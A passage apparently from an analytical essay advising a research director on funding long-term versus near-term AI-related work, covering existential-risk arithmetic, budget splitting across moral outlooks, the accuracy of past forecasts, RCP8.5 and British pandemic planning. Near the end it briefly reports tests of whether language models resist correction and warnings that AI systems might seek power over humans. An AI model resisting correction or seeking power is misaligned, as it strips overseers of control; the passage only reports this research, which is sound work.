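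Thorstad also tries more generous assumptions. If the research cut the risk by a tenth in every future century, it would still be worth only five-ninths of a century at a starting risk of 20%. It would be worth more if later centuries were more valuable than earlier ones. If people spread through space in every direction, a century's value might grow with the cube of the number of centuries elapsed. Cutting the risk by a tenth in one century only would then be worth about 60 centuries at a constant risk of 20%, and about 75 billion centuries at 0.02%.

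The result changes much more if the risk falls after the transition. If it drops to q once people get through this century, survival is worth v/q and the research is worth frv/q. For r = 0.2 and q = 0.0001, the research is worth 2,000fv, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 200 centuries instead of a tenth of one. Nearly all of this value comes from assuming that a safe period follows.

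The danger also has to end soon. The table below gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%. The one-century column follows from the formula above, and the other columns are Thorstad's.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
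| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text gives the value of 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but his table and formula give it for 0.01%.) He compares a short period of danger to a weekend when someone has a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for her to spend heavily on surviving it. If she faced the same risk every day for a year, she would almost certainly die whatever she did, and would do better to enjoy the time she had.

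Thorstad doubts that such a safe period is coming. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful technology, and later technology will be more powerful still. He examines three reasons for expecting safety anyway:

- Humanity may become wiser, as Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped. Thorstad finds this too vague. Suppose nations united, so that a country with 5% of the world's people began to care about everyone. It would then have at most 20 times as much reason to reduce the risk, whereas a fall from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold drop.
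- Richer societies may spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad considers this argument, from Leopold Aschenbrenner, among the best. But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the risk, while most pessimists blame technology, and it assumes that society divides its resources optimally. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since equipment that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it.
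- People may settle other planets. This would protect them from natural disasters, but Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for all existential risks together. A hostile superintelligence or an engineered pandemic could probably reach Mars.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, judged such a safe period unlikely. In the later version, he claims only that the arguments for it are inconclusive. The weaker claim is easier to defend, especially since he leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the danger. Bostrom, for example, thinks an aligned superintelligence could help people avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. Leaving out this possibility is a large omission for a funder whose main scenario involves superintelligence.

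A supporter of work on existential risk can also reply that the research can be very valuable even if a safe period is unlikely. If she gives a safe period a 10% chance, and otherwise expects a constant risk of 20%, the research is worth 0.1 × 2,000fv + 0.9 × fv, or about 201fv. Even a one-in-2,000 chance would make it worth about 2fv, twice its value under constant risk. This is a good reply to anyone who simply finds the evidence inconclusive. As the chance shrinks, though, the case increasingly depends on a tiny probability of an enormous gain, and many people distrust such arguments. The reply also assumes that researchers can tell whether their work lowers the risk, which critics who believe in cluelessness deny.

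An adviser who discounts the future can ignore this dispute. At 1% a year, all later centuries together are worth only about 0.6 times as much as this one, even if nothing could go wrong in them.

These points don't automatically favour the economist's project. If the risk of extinction this century is 20%, cutting it by a hundredth, to 19.8%, prevents about 16 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive now. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth funding for the sake of these people alone. The director would then compare such work with the economist's project by what each achieves for people alive today, without having to predict what happens in later centuries.

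### Do the two kinds of research compete?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, PNAS) tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. In three preregistered online experiments, a total of 10,800 participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones.

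The experiments are good evidence that people who read about extinction can go on worrying about biased software. But money spent on one problem can't be spent on the other, so the experiments don't show that funders can pay for both. Reading a few headlines may also affect people differently from years of news coverage, and the experiments didn't measure how parliaments divide their time or how universities choose whom to hire.

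Near-term and long-term research seem to compete partly because of how they are labelled. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that the two labels mix up four distinctions: whether research concerns today's AI or much more advanced systems, whether the effects come soon or far in the future, whether they are fairly certain or speculative, and whether they are moderate or extreme. A project can be near-term by one of these and long-term by another. For example, a government could use today's face recognition to suppress its opponents and stay in power for generations, so a study of that technology could concern both present systems and very distant effects. A research director with separate budgets for near-term and long-term work might reject the study from both.

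Near-term effects aren't always well understood either. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they did not find that AI was displacing workers generally. These findings could be read as little change across the labour market or as the start of a serious problem for young people in exposed jobs. The gap doesn't by itself show its cause, because firms may have hired fewer beginners for other reasons and young people may have chosen different work.

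The labour economist is therefore also relying on a scenario, one in which today's gap grows and spreads. His advantage is that he will know from employment figures within a few years whether he was right, while the legal scholar may never find out.

### How can disruption damage the long-run future?

The adviser who thinks the two grants support each other has a plausible argument. A treaty on space or AI is useful only while governments keep to it. If many people lost their jobs, voters might choose leaders who promised to abandon the treaty. Governments that tax wages would collect less just as more people needed help. A frightened government might also take emergency powers and never give them up, which could lead to lock-in.

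Disruption could also shorten the time available for safety research. Bostrom considers a world in which AI just short of a full launch helps people make bioweapons, destabilises politics or provokes a major war. If this doubled the death rate, the 1.3-year pause in his scenario would shrink to less than seven months, because waiting would be more dangerous. On his assumptions, keeping the world calmer during the pause would therefore also give safety researchers more time.

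Suppose the economist's project is worth 10 units to people who lose their jobs, and keeping an AI treaty in force is worth 1,000. If better support for those workers made the treaty one percentage point more likely to last, that would add another 10 units, doubling the project's value.

Nobody can measure that percentage point, and almost any good cause can claim to strengthen institutions. Crises also sometimes lead to better institutions. The United States created Social Security during the Great Depression, and governments founded the United Nations at the end of the Second World War. The director should ask the economist which institution he expects to fail, how lost jobs would cause the failure, and who could use his findings to prevent it. If he can't answer, she should count only the direct benefit to workers.

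Measures meant to protect the long run can also cause near-term disruption. Bostrom warns that a pause in AI development could cause a recession and make people see the world as a fight over limited resources. Someone who proposes such a pause for the sake of the long run needs to plan for that disruption, and might need an economist's help.

### Splitting a budget between moral outlooks

After all these arguments, the director may still not know whether future people count equally. Bostrom defended his 2026 paper by saying its view might be one caucus in a "moral parliament". In this imaginary parliament, each moral outlook has seats in proportion to how plausible the director finds it, and the members bargain over what to do.

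A simpler method is to divide the money among the outlooks in proportion to the director's confidence in each. As a hypothetical example, suppose she has $10 million and is 60% confident that only existing people count and 40% confident that everyone counts equally, whenever they live. She would give $6 million to the project that is best on the first view and $4 million to the project that is best on the second.

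| How she spends $10 million | Value if only existing people count | Value if everyone counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| All on support for displaced workers | 100 | 10 |
| All on space law | 10 | 200 |
| $6 million on workers, $4 million on space law | 64 | 86 |
| All on pandemic defences | 80 | 150 |

If only existing people count, splitting the money achieves 36% less than she could have achieved, and if everyone counts equally, 57% less. In return, she avoids the risk of achieving almost nothing, whichever view is right. The loss would be smaller if the first few million dollars in each field did more good than the next few, as they often do.

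A funder can't simply add a project's value under the near-term outlook to its value under the long-term one, because the two outlooks have no agreed common unit. If she put them on one scale, the vast number of possible future people could determine every grant, even if she thought it only 1% likely that they matter as much as people alive today. Many people would split a budget between the outlooks mainly to prevent this.

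In the example, pandemic defences are better than the split by the standards of both outlooks. Members of a moral parliament could find this compromise by bargaining, but they would miss it if each spent their own share on their favourite project. Such a compromise won't always exist, but the director should look for one before dividing the money.

Bargaining matters even more when people with different outlooks want opposite things. Someone who counts only existing people might pay to hasten superintelligence, while someone who counts future people equally might pay to delay it. If the director funded both, much of the money would cancel out. Both sides should be willing to pay for tests that show whether a system is safe to launch, which would prevent both a disastrous launch and an unnecessary delay.

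Each outlook's share of the money depends on judgements that nobody can check. If the funder gave every outlook an equal share, the result would depend on how she counted them. Treating concern for the old and concern for the young as separate outlooks, for example, would give existing people two shares instead of one. Dividing the money in proportion to her confidence in each outlook avoids that problem, but she could still adjust her confidence to suit the applicants she likes. She should therefore write down the shares before she reads the applications.

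## How accurate have long-range pictures of the future been?

The director has been assigning probabilities to scenarios as if she could estimate them. If people can't predict events decades ahead with any accuracy, those probabilities and any ranking of projects based on them mean little.

Researchers can't directly test a scenario about the next few centuries, because the results will come too late to guide today's research and history happens only once. If they give collapse a 10% chance and civilisation survives, that doesn't show the estimate was right, since survival was also possible if the chance was 1% or 40%. But they can check how older forecasts turned out once their dates had passed, whether the early steps of current scenarios are happening, and whether the people who write scenarios have been good at forecasting other things.

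### The forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, who gave scenarios their name, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities independently score each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for a badly misjudged one. A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower. About 45% met this standard, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*.

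Three of the four best-rated forecasts concerned computing or communications: cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. The fourth was that lasers would have many uses. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months, nuclear explosives for mining and power, and cheap ground-based missile defence. Albright advises forecasters to look for lasting trends in underlying technologies, especially where falling costs let more people experiment and so keep the trend going, as happened in computing.

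Kahn and Wiener may have done well on computing simply because they predicted rapid progress almost everywhere, and electronics was the field where it happened. The economist John Kay points out that someone in 1966 who projected the past pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and lifestyles would have expected far more change than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics.

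It is hard to say whether 45% is a good score, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely each innovation was. Vague wording also makes the score less reliable. The judges largely agreed about satellite broadcasts but disagreed a lot about forecasts such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which a generous judge could count as correct because of almost any new exercise class.

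Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to criticise. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion that each innovation was very likely, and that they would probably agree with that opinion in 90% to 95% of cases. They gave the 25 "less likely" innovations on a second list odds of between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities of about 17% to 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they put the first hundred above 83%, and concludes that they were hugely overconfident. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question are right about 70% to 80% of the time. Muehlhauser's inference seems sound, although Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

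### Science fiction writers and professional futurists

People who become famous for a correct prediction may only have been lucky. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, tried to avoid this problem by choosing people who were famous for something else. He asked Arb Research to score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Arb searched 475 files, which held about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and paid contractors to mark each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

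| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, leaving out ambiguous ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |

If the ambiguous predictions counted as failures, the figures would fall to 35%, 40% and 28%. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

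Arb rated the difficulty of each prediction by how far it departed from what people already expected. Asimov got 10 of his 21 hard predictions right and Clarke 14 of 24, but Heinlein only 1 of 17. For example, Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books. One of Heinlein's correct predictions was that nobody would invent time travel.

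Karnofsky calls the record mediocre but far from hopeless. He has an interest in this conclusion, because he has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history and wanted to answer people who think such claims are too speculative. He chose authors fairly carefully, but his sample may still favour good forecasters, since readers might have lost interest in authors whose imagined futures soon looked silly.

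Dan Luu, a software engineer, was much less impressed. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and checked those whose predictions were old and clear enough to score. Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Others, such as John Naisbitt, had been too vague to score. Luu thinks most of the futurists understood their subjects only superficially, applied one or two big ideas to everything, and never seriously examined their past mistakes.

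For contrast, Luu looked at a few people he remembered as having predicted well. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50% on nine predictions from 2004, most of them about the following five to ten years. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his bets, mainly by betting against people who had made rash claims. Luu admits that choosing people from memory could bias the comparison. This is a serious weakness, because he was more likely to remember people whose predictions had come true. The director also can't learn much about a transition from Caplan's method, because Caplan rarely bets on a big change until it is already likely.

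Kurzweil's case shows how much a score depends on the scorer. A widely repeated claim is that 86% of his predictions were right, counting 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu checked the Wikipedia list cited for that claim and arrived at 7%. Another project scored the predictions for 2009 that Kurzweil had made in 1999, and found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. The scorers used different lists and differed in how strictly they held him to what he had written.

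Sometimes a scorer revises its own mark. Arb first marked as correct Heinlein's prediction that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft through a continent-wide radar net. A reader objected that autopilots and airborne command posts were not such a system, and thought the prediction was wrong. Arb agreed to change the mark to ambiguous.

### Experts on slow political change

Forecasts are easier to score when they give probabilities for precise questions. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each of about 20 countries or other actors was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede.

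The researchers used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Experts did well on nuclear weapons even at 25 years, scoring 0.05 compared with 0.08 for well-educated non-experts (lower is better). A formula that gave every country the true average rate of change scored 0.10, even though nobody could have known that rate in advance. The experts gave an average probability of 72% to changes that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. When experts gave a change more than a 50% chance, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

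Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders. Both groups scored 0.15 at 25 years, only slightly better than the formula's 0.17, and their errors grew about two and a half times as fast as for nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues cite one expert's 1997 reasoning about nuclear weapons as an example of real insight. The expert worried about India, Pakistan and North Korea because nationalism there was stronger than sanctions, and expected Israel and the United States to make it hard for Middle Eastern countries to build a bomb.

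The study deliberately made forecasting easier by asking about things that change slowly and have known causes, and Tetlock and colleagues say the period turned out to be calm. Only four people in 1988 and eleven in 1997 counted as nuclear experts, and most answers were rushed. So the result shows that some forecasts can be useful after 25 years, but not that most are, let alone that anyone can forecast a transition as deep as the agricultural revolution.

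The forecasts of nuclear war are closer to the director's problem. In 1997 the experts gave an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others said 18%. No one did, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had, despite knowing just as much. For the next hundred years, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so even if the experts were better forecasters, relying on them wouldn't give the director a better estimate.

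### Why there is so little evidence

In a 2019 study published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser looked at why long-range forecasts are hard to score. Many are too vague, and even a precise one can be impossible to check if the necessary information is secret, unreliable or missing. For example, a government agency may stop measuring the relevant quantity before the forecast comes due.

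The accuracy of a forecast is easier to measure when the wording is specific. A 1980 forecast had the world's population growing by 55%, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure for 2000 was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4% too high. No such error can be calculated for a prediction that a "new global consciousness" would emerge.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that AI forecasting also lacks resolved forecasts with which to check anyone's judgement. (Language models wrote most of this RAND report's first draft, and researchers directed and checked it.) In the large survey of AI researchers that it cites, the median date for machines to outperform humans at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116, though many people would treat these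 as nearly the same event. Both dates had moved closer since a survey one year earlier, the first by 13 years and the second by 48. An expert who is right about one of these dates may still have answered a different question from the director's.

### Do early successes count?

Most AI forecasts haven't come due, so people judge accuracy by those that have. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk with subject experts and "superforecasters", who had excellent records on shorter-range questions. A follow-up found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 2%, and experts at about 9%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

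This is a reason not to dismiss a fast transition just because experts do. But it doesn't show that the director should make every date earlier. Kahn, Wiener and Kurzweil mostly expected change too soon, whereas these forecasters expected it too late, so she has no standard correction to apply. AI has also improved unusually quickly at contest mathematics, and a system can win a medal long before it changes how people live.

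In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within about three years. In February 2026 the group compared the scenario's first year with what had happened, and estimated that measurable progress had run at roughly two-thirds of the predicted pace. At that pace, developments that the scenario fits into two years would take about three. The group deserves credit for making claims specific enough to be proved wrong. But people who grade their own forecasts can interpret their predictions generously, so outsiders should repeat the comparison.

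Even if all the scenario's predictions for the first year came true, that would be little evidence for its later ones. The early predictions mostly extend trends that were already visible, such as AI completing longer tasks, while the later ones depend on AI greatly speeding up AI research and on how governments react. A sceptic who expects neither the speed-up nor the reaction could have made the same predictions for the first year.

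Suppose the director gives a fast transition a 30% chance. She thinks the early steps had an 80% chance of happening if a fast transition is coming and a 70% chance if it isn't. After seeing them happen, she should raise her estimate to

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 33%

The early steps would be much stronger evidence if they were unlikely without a fast transition. If their chance of happening without one had been 20% instead of 70%, her estimate would have risen to 63%. She should therefore look for the earliest step on which the scenario's supporters and critics disagree, and wait to see whether it happens.

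Kurzweil's 1999 predictions were less accurate for 2019 than for 2009. About half of those for 2009 were at least weakly true. Among those for 2019, according to Karnofsky, false and weakly false predictions outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. The 2009 results were therefore a poor guide to how accurate the later predictions would be.

### The cost of a detailed story

A scenario such as *AI 2027* comes true only if many things happen in order. If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. Because each step seems likely, a reader can easily finish the story believing that the ending is likely too.

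Adding detail to a story can even make it seem more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an invasion followed by a suspension cannot be more likely than a suspension alone. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Stories are easier to believe when they give reasons for events, as the invasion does for the suspension.

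*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, a forum post about a forecasting tournament, goes too far in arguing that long-range forecasts depend on so many conditional steps that they are more like opinion polls than predictions. An outcome can usually come about in more than one way. The nuclear experts only had to see that Pakistan had the means and the motive to test a bomb, and that sanctions probably wouldn't stop it. They didn't have to predict each step. If one scenario has an 11% chance and nine mutually exclusive alternatives with the same outcome have a 5% chance each, the outcome has a 56% chance.

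People also make the opposite mistake and underestimate risks that build up over time. If nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening each year, and each year is independent, the chance over a century is 63%, but most people guess much lower. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years usually raised their estimates too little for longer periods. So the director may overestimate the chance of the particular disaster in a vivid scenario while underestimating the chance that something similar will eventually happen.

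She can reduce both errors by asking which steps a project needs. If the legal scholar's work needs only three of the ten steps to be useful, and each has an 80% chance given the one before, the relevant probability is about 51%, not 11%. The other seven steps shouldn't affect the grant.

### What has been easier to predict

The direction of a technology has been easier to predict than its date, at least where costs were already falling steadily. But forecasters have to check that the trend is real. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu found that the actual rise was about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that the rate was steady or falling. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved his date from 2011 to 2029.

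Forecasts based on physical limits are even safer, but they are often too obvious to help. Heinlein was right to rule out time travel, for example, but that would not have changed any funder's decisions. A limit is more useful when it rules out something that people are seriously planning.

Predictions about what machines will be able to do have been more accurate than predictions about what people will do with them. In Arb's figures, Asimov was right about 73% of the time on purely technical predictions, but only 32% on those about how technology would affect the economy or culture. Clarke's figures were 51% and 40%, and Heinlein's 41% and 19%. The samples are small, and the social predictions may have been harder, but other cases fit the pattern. Kay notes that automated grocery stores became technically possible but people didn't want them. Ord told Wiblin that between about 1880 and 1920,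 intellectuals of many kinds assumed everyone would change the genetic make-up of future generations once they could. People now have much of that ability, but almost nobody uses it that way, because people came to think it was wrong.

Political change seems predictable over decades only where a few known causes matter a lot, as with nuclear weapons. The scholar's asteroid grant depends partly on technology and partly on politics. Clarke predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Only a handful of landers had reached it by then, but he was right that robots would go there before people. The director can therefore have some confidence that machines will one day work on asteroids, but much less about which decade it will happen in. The scholar wants to study how governments will respond to the first company that claims an asteroid, and the director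 can have even less confidence in predictions about that.

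## What has happened when scenarios steered research?

The director also needs to know what happened to fields that organised their work around a particular future, because research based on a mistaken scenario is sometimes useful, and people can study the wrong thing even when their scenario is accurate. Climate science, British pandemic planning and early research on AI risk are among the best-known examples.

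### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Climate models need so much computing power that researchers can run only a few emissions scenarios. They used four for the 2013 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. In the highest, RCP8.5, greenhouse gases and other influences trap an extra 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. Carbon dioxide emissions triple and coal use rises fivefold in this scenario, according to *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026).

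Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, explains that the developers of RCP8.5 wanted a very high case and chose one at around the 90th percentile of the published scenarios without climate policy. A high scenario lets researchers explore the worst risks, and strong warming is easier to tell apart from natural variation.

RCP8.5's position at the 90th percentile of published scenarios doesn't mean it had a 10% chance. As *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* points out, nobody had designed those scenarios to be equally likely. If modellers had published another hundred low-emission scenarios, RCP8.5 would have ranked higher without becoming any less likely.

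Many readers mistook RCP8.5 for the expected future, partly because it was the only one of the four RCP scenarios that assumed no climate policy. Its developers had also called it "a high-emission business as usual scenario", meaning one at the high end of scenarios without climate policy, but hundreds of later papers dropped that qualification. A fuller set of scenarios would have shown how many other such futures were possible, but it came out in 2017, about five years late. Keywan Riahi, who led the RCP8.5 paper, told Hausfather he wished he had been clearer.

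In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that people should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one, because clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had levelled off. Experts disagreed about how likely RCP8.5 was. In one survey, energy specialists gave it a 5% chance among futures without climate policy, but a study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus put the chance of exceeding it by 2100 at 35%.

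The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy for people to drop the phrase "business as usual" but didn't think this would change much of substance. Pielke and Ritchie (2020), in *Systemic Misuse of Scenarios in Climate Research and Assessment*, raised the deeper objection that researchers were comparing scenarios that assumed quite different paths of global development. A reader could then attribute a difference in warming to climate policy when part of it came from different assumptions about population or technology.

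In *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended using the scenario to judge risks over the next few decades. Their institute, Woodwell Climate, reports in *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk* that total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of RCP8.5. The three researchers also thought the scenario was the best match for current and announced policies until mid-century.

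The 1% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the four pathways start from the same historical emissions in 2005 and had little time to diverge by 2020. When critics applied the same method to the newer scenarios, two with moderate emissions fitted much better than the successor to RCP8.5. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* describes recent emissions as largely following a middle-of-the-road scenario. But Schwalm and colleagues were right that someone planning for 2040 doesn't need a scenario to stay plausible until 2100.

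The next IPCC assessment will use a new set of scenarios. Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, call the old high-end emissions implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the highest scenario of each generation through one simple climate model:

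| Highest scenario | Published | Warming by 2100 | 5% to 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRES A1FI | 2000 | 4.6°C | 3.5 to 6.1°C |
| RCP8.5 | 2011 | 4.9°C | 3.7 to 6.5°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | 2017 | 4.6°C | 3.5 to 6.2°C |
| High | 2026 | 3.3°C | 2.6 to 4.4°C |

The new High scenario assumes that governments abandon existing climate policies. Its warming continues after 2100 and by 2150 roughly matches the level in RCP8.5 in 2100. Van Vuuren and colleagues give no probabilities and warn against treating the Medium scenario, in which policy stays as it was in 2025, as the most likely. That warning may not be enough, because Medium is now the obvious candidate for a new "business as usual", and RCP8.5's developers had also said that they attached no likelihood to their scenario.

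President Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. Climate scientists replied on their blog RealClimate (2026) that each round of modelling gets new scenarios and that people had expected this change for years. Although new scenarios were due, calling the old one "implausible" was not a routine judgement.

Much of the research based on RCP8.5 is still usable. A study of what 4°C of warming does to wheat remains relevant, because the world could reach 4°C even with lower emissions if the climate is unusually sensitive. But a study is misleading if it gives the decade in which harvests fail under RCP8.5 and presents this as what will happen without climate policy.

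In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021), Pielke and Ritchie call the misuse of scenarios one of the century's most significant failures of scientific integrity. This seems too harsh, since RCP8.5's developers had stated its purpose and other scientists openly criticised its misuse. But the correction was slow. The IPCC's advice against presenting such scenarios as business as usual, quoted in Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5*, appeared in 2022, eleven years after the pathway was published.

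### Britain's plan for influenza

Pandemic influenza topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). The ranking was reasonable, because influenza had caused four pandemics since 1918, but the government wrongly assumed that any other outbreak would be small. Its 2017 register allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza but only up to 100 from another new infectious disease.

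The UK's official Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in July 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and treated the spread of a new influenza virus as unstoppable. Officials therefore planned mainly to cope with the sick and the dead, and gave much less thought to preventing infections through mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine.

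Mengesha and colleagues emphasise that the plans didn't anticipate how readily people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. If people can infect others before they feel ill, asking only the sick to stay at home will miss many sources of infection. But imagining the right kind of virus wouldn't have been enough. In 2016 officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, and still kept the influenza strategy.

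Some research outside the main scenario proved useful. Before 2020, scientists at Oxford were already testing a vaccine against MERS, and they used the same technique for their COVID-19 vaccine. A funder who supported only research on the most likely pandemic would not have funded the MERS work.

The Inquiry also found that officials' advisers lacked the freedom to disagree and that outsiders rarely challenged them, which led to groupthink. It recommended bringing in "red teams" to find faults in plans, and considering a wider range of scenarios than a single reasonable worst case. Mengesha and colleagues report that in 2026 the government had its assessment of 23 emergency capabilities red-teamed for the first time. Its national risk assessment still leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

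### What early AI researchers expected

In the 2010s the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, were among the few organisations studying the dangers of superintelligence. In his 2014 book, Bostrom considered several ways it might arrive, including copying a human brain into software in detail, for which FHI had published a technical roadmap in 2008. MIRI's 2014 research agenda was more mathematical. It covered how an ideal agent should reason about mathematical facts it hasn't had time to work out, how it could trust a successor more capable than itself, and how to build an agent that would let people correct it.

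The systems that arrived were language models, which companies train on vast amounts of human writing and then adjust, partly with human feedback. Nobody writes down a final goal for them or proves theorems about their reasoning, and most of MIRI's mathematics has had little influence on how companies build them. The question about correction has stayed more relevant, and researchers now test whether language models resist being corrected. 80,000 Hours also sees early warning signs that AI systems might try to take power from humans, which both institutes worried about. The institutes may therefore have predicted the danger better than they predicted the kind of machine that would pose it.

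People still dispute how badly the early picture failed. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4's good grasp of what people value showed that part of the problem was easier than MIRI had thought. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and that the difficulty was making it act on them. His reply is consistent with much of his earlier writing, but it gives critics no obvious way to test his view, because a model that behaves well today might still behave badly once it is much more capable.

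In 2016 Open Philanthropy had technical experts review some of MIRI's papers and was fairly critical, comparing the research to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It still gave MIRI $500,000. The next year it gave $3.75 million, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had praised a new MIRI paper on uncertainty in mathematics. A funder's opinion of the same programme could therefore change considerably within about a year, depending on which paper an expert read.

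MIRI later became pessimistic about its own work. In 2020 it reported that a line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and in 2024 it said it would concentrate on public communication and policy.

Early work on digital minds was often about a copied human brain, or conscious people whom a superintelligence simulated and then deleted. If a copied brain works just as the original did, it is natural to think that it can suffer too. It is harder to tell whether language models can suffer, because they learn from human writing and so would produce convincing sentences about suffering whether or not they felt anything.

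The question of whether AI systems deserve moral consideration remained relevant even as the kind of AI changed. 80,000 Hours credits Bostrom and Carl Shulman with pioneering the idea that they might, and says "AI welfare" is now on Anthropic's agenda. In 2025 Anthropic let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models have interests. The measure takes little effort and is not evidence that they do, but the company was acting on a concern that would have seemed very strange in 2014.

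### Why a field keeps using the wrong scenario

RCP8.5 stayed in use partly for convenience. Once many teams have used a scenario, the next team needs to use it to compare results, even if nobody thinks the scenario is likely. Readers can then mistake how often a scenario is studied for how likely it is. If 60 out of 100 papers study the worst case, 60 will describe terrible outcomes, whether the chance of that case is 30% or 3%.

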